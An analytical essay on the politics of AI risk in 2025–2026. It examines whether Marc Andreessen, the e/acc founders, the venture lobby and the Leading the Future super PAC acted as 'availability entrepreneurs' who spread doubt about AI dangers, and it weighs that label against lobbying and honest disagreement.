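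US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Many had nothing to do with catastrophe, but dismissive language in Washington does not seem to have made state lawmakers embarrassed to propose AI rules. Supporting preemption may have been politically riskier. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and policies of an imaginary candidate and found that Republicans in strongly Republican states lost support if they wanted to override state AI laws. The researchers caution that people are bad at predicting how they will vote.

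### Why did safety return in 2026?

In March 2026 the White House published a national AI policy framework aimed mostly at overriding state rules. Three months later the administration was intervening directly in the release of AI models.

Concern about hacking seems to have driven much of the change in government policy. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could break into computer systems. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was less clear. That month Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most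 advanced models until July. OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

This was remarkable for an administration that had criticised its predecessor for regulating too much, but it was only a partial return to earlier concerns about AI risk. The officials were worried about cyberattacks and national security, which had remained acceptable to discuss throughout 2025. They did not start talking about extinction as politicians had in 2023, and they continued to oppose state regulation.

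Officials may have reversed so quickly because they had merely been copying one another, or because they had sincerely judged the risk to be low on the evidence they had in 2025 and changed their minds when a model started breaking into computers. Personnel mattered too, since Sacks had left his post as AI adviser by the time Swartz wrote about the April survey.

Official language moved towards the campaigners' position in 2025 and partly back in 2026. The investors probably contributed to the 2025 shift through appointments, access and arguments that officials repeated. The new administration and the rivalry with China would have pushed in the same direction without them, and there is no evidence so far that the shift happened because people copied one another.

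### What evidence would reveal a cascade?

Researchers could track officials by coding every statement about AI risk that, say, 200 legislators and civil servants made from 2022 to 2026. They could also record who first used phrases such as "doomer" or "regulatory capture" and who repeated them. If the change came from a cascade, officials who had voiced concern in 2023 would drop the subject or switch sides after their colleagues did. If it came from elections and appointments, most individuals would stay consistent while the group's membership changed. Comparing confidential interviews with the same officials' speeches would show whether they were still worried but hiding it.

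Pollsters would need to ask members of the public both what they believe and what they think others believe. The answers would help show whether worried people keep quiet because they wrongly think others find the fear silly. Pollsters might find this more often among engineers and startup founders than in a national sample, because investors' approval matters more to them.

The missing experiment is simple. Researchers could show some people, chosen at random, the claim that warnings about AI come from companies seeking to shut out competitors. They could then compare them with everyone else on how dangerous they think AI is and how willing they are to say so in front of others. They should repeat the questions some weeks later, since persuasion often fades. A campaign could test its own advertisements the same way by choosing at random which towns see them.

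## Do these actors fit the availability-entrepreneur model?

Marc Andreessen knew the theory of availability cascades well before he wrote his best-known essays on AI. On 5 April 2022 he recommended the Kuran and Sunstein article on Twitter as one of three main papers and books about "the current thing", internet slang for whatever cause everyone has just taken up. He later explained the theory at length in a newsletter post, "Availability Cascades", and called it the most important idea he had encountered in 20 years. The post is undated, but a link round-up from 8 March 2023 quotes one of its closing lines, so he published it at least about three months before "Why AI Will Save the World".

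### What the post on cascades proves

In the post, Andreessen says that news organisations, politicians, activists, professors and nonprofits exist to start and spread cascades. He calls startup founders availability entrepreneurs too, because being good at marketing means being good at starting a cascade about a product. He does not list investors. He says the post itself is his attempt to spark an availability cascade about availability cascades.

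The post shows that Andreessen understands how cascades work and that he was once willing, at least half jokingly, to start one. But it never mentions AI, and it offers little evidence of why he wrote his essays about AI.

Someone who had absorbed the theory might have used it as a guide to writing those essays, or might just as easily have sincerely seen the alarm about AI as the kind of cascade the theory describes. Andreessen opens the post with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep people alarmed with hobgoblins, most of them imaginary, so he was evidently watching for false alarms. A strategist and a sincere believer would have been about equally likely to write the post, so it is poor evidence of which he is.

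The post uses "cascade" so broadly that almost anyone with something to say is trying to start one. Andreessen counts individualism and democracy among history's cascades, along with Communism and Nazism, so he was not admitting to anything he thought shameful.

Andreessen wrote that you cannot judge the importance of a topic by the presence, size or absence of a cascade. Three months later, he cited a long history of moral panics as a reason to doubt the panic about AI. By his own rule, the amount of alarm about AI is not evidence for or against the danger being real.

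### The four tests

Under Kuran and Sunstein's definition, an availability entrepreneur understands how cascades work, tries to steer people's attention or interpretation, has an agenda, and aims to start a chain of imitation. The table lists Leading the Future's election committees and nonprofit arm separately because they do different work.

| Campaigner | Working knowledge | Steers attention | Agenda | Aims to start a chain |
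|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders of e/acc | Yes | Yes, with memes and labels | Ideological and commercial | Yes, by their own account |
| Andreessen as essayist | Yes, in detail | Yes | Ideological and commercial | Probably, above all in the manifesto |
| Venture lobby | Very likely | Yes, mostly towards flaws in bills | Mostly commercial | Only in its public campaigns |
| Leading the Future's election committees | Yes, of how fear spreads among politicians | Rarely towards AI | Mostly commercial | Not about AI |
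| Build American AI | Probably | Yes, towards jobs and China | Mostly commercial | Probably |

The agenda test hardly separates them, since everyone in politics has an agenda. The aim to start a chain does most of the sorting.

The founders of e/acc fit the model most clearly. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, has talked of memetic warfare and of engineering an ideology to go viral. In a podcast interview published by Fridman (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said that people are afraid to explore half-formed ideas under their own names, and that pseudonyms help them reach truths they otherwise would not. This self-censorship is close to what Kuran and Sunstein call knowledge falsification. Verdon said that as Jezos he took his own thoughts and made them "a bit more extreme".

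Verdon's defenders think this overstates his importance. Pirate Wires, a newsletter that objected when Forbes exposed his identity, described a man with "so little influence or power", an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers on an anonymous Twitter account. Forbes had justified the story by saying his influence was growing. Whether he fits the model doesn't depend on which of them is right, because an availability entrepreneur does not have to succeed. Kuran and Sunstein also allow for local cascades, which stay within one place, one social group or a core of activists. If e/acc started a cascade at all, it was probably a local one among engineers and investors.

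Andreessen's June 2023 essay fits the model awkwardly. Ideas spread by imitation only if people can repeat them, and few people repeat 7,000 words of argument about inequality and the lump of labour. His manifesto fits much better because it is largely a series of short declarations, many beginning "We believe", and a reader can copy any of them into a post without the rest. This is still an inference from the form of the text, and Andreessen may have written a creed simply because he felt strongly about the subject.

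### How a label can silence people without persuading them

The labels "doomer" and "decel" affect people's reputations. Kuran and Sunstein write that a person joins a cascade once she crosses her "threshold of resistance". A simple example shows how much a small change in those thresholds can affect a cascade.

Suppose ten engineers in an office all privately worry about AI. The boldest will say so whatever anyone else does. Another will speak once one colleague has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. Once the boldest speaks, the rest follow in turn until all ten have voiced their worry.

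Now suppose "doomer" catches on as an insult, and each engineer wants one more ally than before. Even the boldest now waits for somebody else to go first, so nobody speaks. All ten are as worried as they were, but a new colleague who hears no worries may conclude that there is nothing to worry about, which would turn a reputational effect into an informational one.

The insult would have had the same effect if it had silenced only the boldest person. Real offices depend less on one person than this one does. If two people would speak up whether or not anyone else did, deterring one of them would not change the outcome.

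The example also works in the accelerationists' favour. In an office where optimists kept quiet for fear of looking greedy or reckless, someone posting under a pseudonym, with nothing to lose, could play the part of the boldest engineer. So the movement may have made optimists more willing to speak and people worried about AI risk less willing, and a count of posts would not show which effect was larger.

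Critics of e/acc also use reputational pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* complains of "smears" that treat anyone open to machine minds as content to see an AI murder everyone. The commenter points out that Jezos did not expect such an outcome, because he thought a world with less consciousness would be worth less. An engineer who fears being called an apologist for extinction has as much reason to keep quiet as one who fears being called a doomer.

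### Letters, hearings and advertisements

The venture lobby opposed Senator Scott Wiener's bill in two ways. In its letter to Wiener, a16z tried to change one official's mind, which could work without him repeating anything it said. More than 140 companies publicly signed Y Combinator's letter, so every reader could see how many others already agreed. The claims against the bill then spread from one prominent opponent to another, although nobody has shown that the investors planned for them to spread that way.

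Kuran and Sunstein describe a common pattern in which an interest group supplies information to legislators, who hold hearings where the group can testify and publicise its cause, and journalists then spread the message. a16z used official settings in a similar way. It told a House of Lords committee that researchers had solved the "black box" problem, and one of its partners told a Senate forum the same thing. The claim was false, and it was the closest the lobby came to saying that AI itself was safe enough. Most of its other material argued that particular bills were bad, which makes those bills seem like the wrong way to act on a risk but doesn't make the risk seem small.

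The firm also competes directly over what the public believes. On 5 May 2026 a16z published *The AI Job Apocalypse Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay by its general partner David George. Fortune (2026) reported that he dismissed the prospect as "unhelpful marketing" and bad economics. George argues that more efficient computing put about a million bookkeepers out of work but created about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts. Readers can check this evidence about the risk, but it doesn't show how many of the bookkeepers became analysts, or what happens if the next machine can do the analysts' work as well. His charge of "marketing" is instead about the motives of the people who raise the alarm.

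Leading the Future's election committees fit the model worst, because advertisements that leave out AI give voters nothing about it to repeat. Pressure on legislators differs from a cascade because it doesn't depend on people copying one another. A meme would be useless with only one reader, but a threat to spend $8 million against a legislator would frighten her just as much if she had no colleagues to copy.

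The theory explains one part of the election strategy well. When Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, claimed credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, it gave other politicians a vivid example of what might happen to them. One famous defeat is easy to recall, so losing a seat can seem more likely than it is. This is the ordinary kind of availability entrepreneurship, which raises alarm about a danger, but the danger here was to politicians' careers and did not involve AI.

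Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, is closer to the model. Its advertisements and paid influencers do talk about AI, and Kuran and Sunstein note that people rarely have time to find out who is behind a news story. But the group mostly promotes jobs and a single national policy, so it is better at drawing attention away from AI risk than at arguing that the risk is small.

### Are they one campaign?

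Andreessen is the main reason to think these actors fit the model. He wrote the essays, co-founded the firm that led the lobbying and, with Ben Horowitz, is the largest donor to Leading the Future. He also promoted e/acc. According to upcarta, a website that collects people's recommendations, he recommended a podcast episode with Jezos and bayeslord on 11 March 2023 and called it "a gift" to have such content for free. This was probably within days of his post on cascades. That October, he put the two accounts first in the manifesto's list of patron saints.

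The investor Joe Lonsdale also connects these actors. He gave $250,000 to American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, and he interviewed Verdon on his podcast. In *Ep 76*, he introduced e/acc as "the antidote" to decades of dystopian science fiction and as an important movement that "resonates with us". He has also recorded an episode with Andreessen about tariffs.

This shows that they know and like one another, which is unsurprising in the small world of Silicon Valley investing. Lonsdale's donation was only a hundredth of Andreessen's. Many hosts interview people whose movements they do not run. Neither of e/acc's two best-known founders is among Leading the Future's main donors.

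The other large donors make it harder to believe that this is a single campaign. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, a third of the $75 million that they, Andreessen and Horowitz gave in total. The other campaigners had warned about companies like OpenAI. Andreessen's "bootleggers" were chief executives who wanted regulation to protect them from start-ups, and in December 2023 Verdon told Fridman that effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI". An alliance between these campaigners and OpenAI's president is much easier to explain as a shared effort to stop certain state laws than as the next stage of a movement against concentrated power.

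These actors also want different things. Verdon looks forward to intelligence moving beyond biology, while Leading the Future has promised "smart guardrails" and supported the weaker version of New York's safety law. A planned campaign might divide its work this way, with radicals shifting the debate and moderates winning votes. Private messages or shared budgets could show such a plan, but e/acc and the lobbyists are known only to have promoted each other. In contrast, a16z's founders openly helped launch and fund Leading the Future. So the lobbyists and the super PAC belong to the same campaign, and e/acc is better described as an ally that the investors admired.

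### Is it manufactured doubt?

Critics of the AI industry often compare it to the tobacco industry. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how cigarette companies responded in the 1950s to evidence that smoking causes cancer. The companies only had to persuade people that the science was unsettled and that regulation should wait, not that cigarettes were safe. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway found the same strategy, and some of the same scientists, in later fights over acid rain and climate change.

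If the AI campaigners were doing this, one would expect them to attack an expert consensus, promote their own scientists and call for more research before anyone acts. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis from people who fear AI partly fits, because it put the whole burden of proof on them, as the tobacco companies did with their critics. But AI researchers have never agreed about the risk of extinction as doctors did about smoking. The campaigners also mostly express certainty, saying that researchers had "resolved" the black box problem, that fear of a murderous AI was a "category error" and that mass unemployment was a "complete fantasy".

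Tobacco companies' internal files eventually showed that they privately accepted much of what they denied in public. Nobody has published anything comparable from the AI investors. The closest evidence is the black box episode, in which an a16z partner admitted when pressed that the claim was untrue, but the claim could also have been careless.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, saw the parallel with tobacco years before any of these campaigns began. In the first of two 2018 papers, he asked whether people might use scepticism about superintelligence for political ends, such as avoiding regulation or protecting research funding. He found hints of this, but no advertising campaigns and few attacks on worried scholars, though both have since appeared.

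Baum also gave reasons to expect such a campaign to work unusually well. Many of the relevant experts build AI and would rather not face restrictions. The uncertainty is hard to resolve, because testing a superintelligence might itself be catastrophic. Some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks through which people get their information. He added that a company might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. David Sacks has made a similar charge against Anthropic, except that he thinks Anthropic wants the regulation.

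The campaigns have not followed Baum's outline very closely. He was thinking of arguments about superintelligence, but the biggest spender on elections hardly mentions AI. He expected the pressure to come from large companies such as Google and Baidu, but most of Leading the Future's traceable money came from two investors and one executive's household.

In his second paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum proposed creating "reputational costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence. He also suggested legal requirements like those that followed a court case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, and steering media attention away from debates about whether the misinformation might be true.

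These are an availability entrepreneur's methods, used for the opposite purpose. They are easier to defend in the case of smoking, where a court could rely on settled science. With superintelligence, it is often unclear which side is misinformed, and a penalty for being wrong would also deter people who turned out to be right. Baum does accept that false beliefs might lead people either to build a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe or to refrain from building one that would have prevented a catastrophe. He also recommended educating prominent speakers and building expert consensus, which carry much less risk of silencing anyone.

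### A countermovement, a lobby or an honest disagreement?

Sociologists use "countermovement" for a movement that forms to resist another one, usually after the other has started to win. This concept explains e/acc's timing and choice of enemy better than cascade theory does. The founders based their name on effective altruism's to mock it. Verdon told Fridman that effective altruism had begun as a healthy community for engineers and intellectuals, then formed organisations, moved money around and became "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power". Leading the Future also appeared after its opponents had begun to get laws through state legislatures. But the concept explains little about how beliefs spread once a movement exists, so someone can start a countermovement and also be an availability entrepreneur.

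Plain lobbying best describes most of what a16z did in Sacramento and almost everything Leading the Future's committees did. A lobbyist concentrates on particular bills and the officials who vote on them, and avoids any subject on which voters disagree with him. Lobbying therefore explains the advertisements about Trump and the cost of living, but not a manifesto with 56 patron saints or a set of principles built on thermodynamics. A lobbyist trying to defeat a bill would not have asked for either, and the manifesto gave critics something to quote against the firm.

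People who sincerely disagree, unlike availability entrepreneurs, should tend to hold their views before they profit from them and to make arguments that are inconvenient for their side. Andreessen does fairly well on both counts. In 2014 he was already tweeting about "robots eating all the jobs (or not)", years before the boom in AI start-ups, although his firm had plenty of other technology investments to protect. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he said that for the first 15 or 20 years of his career he had faced a "wall of skepticism" about whether technology mattered, so he may well see warnings about AI as more of the same.

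Andreessen also made at least one argument that was ill-suited to a campaign against regulation, because it relied on regulation to protect jobs. According to a summary by the founder Immad Akhund, preserved on upcarta, "Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment", published in early March 2023, argued that most of the American economy would consist of industries suffering from regulatory capture, so AI would not be able to take the jobs in them.

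Verdon, too, has technical reasons for his view. He told Fridman that people who fear AI expect it to suddenly work out how to manipulate matter and build tiny robots. Having spent nearly a decade applying AI to engineering matter, he thought this was much harder than they realised. An AI would need many samples, either from nature or from accurate simulations that require a lot of computing, and gathering information always takes computing and energy. This is a good reply to stories in which a machine invents a new weapon overnight. It is less reassuring if the worry is an AI that attacks computers, since it can test attacks on software quickly and with few resources.

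The LessWrong commenter thought the real dispute was about whether markets naturally make AI behave well. People can disagree about that in good faith, and it would explain why accelerationists are relaxed about dangers that alarm others. If accelerationists are sincere, they are not manufacturing doubt, which would require promoting a view they privately know to be false. They could still fit the availability-entrepreneur model, because an availability entrepreneur can believe everything he says.

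### Objections to the label

Calling someone an availability entrepreneur can be a way to avoid answering his arguments. A reader who accepts the label may feel excused from finding out whether he is right, as can happen when accelerationists call their opponents "doomers". The two sides already question each other's motives. Disconnect, a newsletter hostile to the technology industry, quoted Andreessen's jibes about people "paid to be doomers" and replied sarcastically that he "clearly has no ulterior motives", since good news about AI would raise the value of AI companies. Both accusations may be accurate, but neither affects how likely an AI catastrophe is.

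The label's one legitimate use is in deciding how much weight to give repetition. For example, the prominent opponents of SB 1047 who cited one another added independent judgements only to the extent that they had checked the bill themselves. The same applies to warnings about AI. If 50 articles about extinction all trace back to one open letter, together they deserve roughly the same weight as the letter alone.

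Andreessen's version of the label can fairly be criticized as too broad to mean anything, since it covers nearly everyone who speaks in public. The four tests are narrower. Groups that warn about AI certainly include availability entrepreneurs, and a campaign to get Congress to take extinction seriously would pass the tests as easily as e/acc does. But a private letter to a senator would not pass, nor would $372,000 of advertising about a "MAGA warrior". The tests fit Verdon but not most of Leading the Future's spending.

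Availability entrepreneurs may also be doing good. Kuran and Sunstein mention corporations that publicise huge damages awards, but add in a footnote that the corporations' concerns may be justified. Their examples of social changes involving cascades include the struggle for black civil rights, feminism, the anti-tax movement and the worldwide turn towards market-friendly policies. They think availability entrepreneurs sometimes perform "vital social services" by saying what others are afraid to say. In one example, they suppose that global warming is a serious problem but that people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic. Those who privately agree then keep quiet, and someone has to speak out.

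Accelerationists can claim this role for themselves. The New Atlantis called accelerationism "an overdue corrective to years of doom and gloom in Silicon Valley". If the alarm about AI is exaggerated, a campaign against it would be a public service, as calming the residents of Love Canal would have been if their fears were as unfounded as Kuran and Sunstein believe. It could spare people needless anxiety and keep governments from blocking useful technology. This is a strong defence, and it doesn't depend on the campaigners' motives.

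The fit depends on the alarm being exaggerated, which the two sides dispute. People who warn of extinction can also say that they are breaking a silence, and that "doomer" is today's word for a fanatic. An argument such as Verdon's about the difficulty of manipulating matter does more damage to a false alarm than to a true one, because people can check whether it holds. Ridicule works about equally well on both. A campaign that relied on arguments would therefore be useful if the alarm was false and fairly harmless if it was true, while one that relied on ridicule would be most dangerous if the people it silenced were right.
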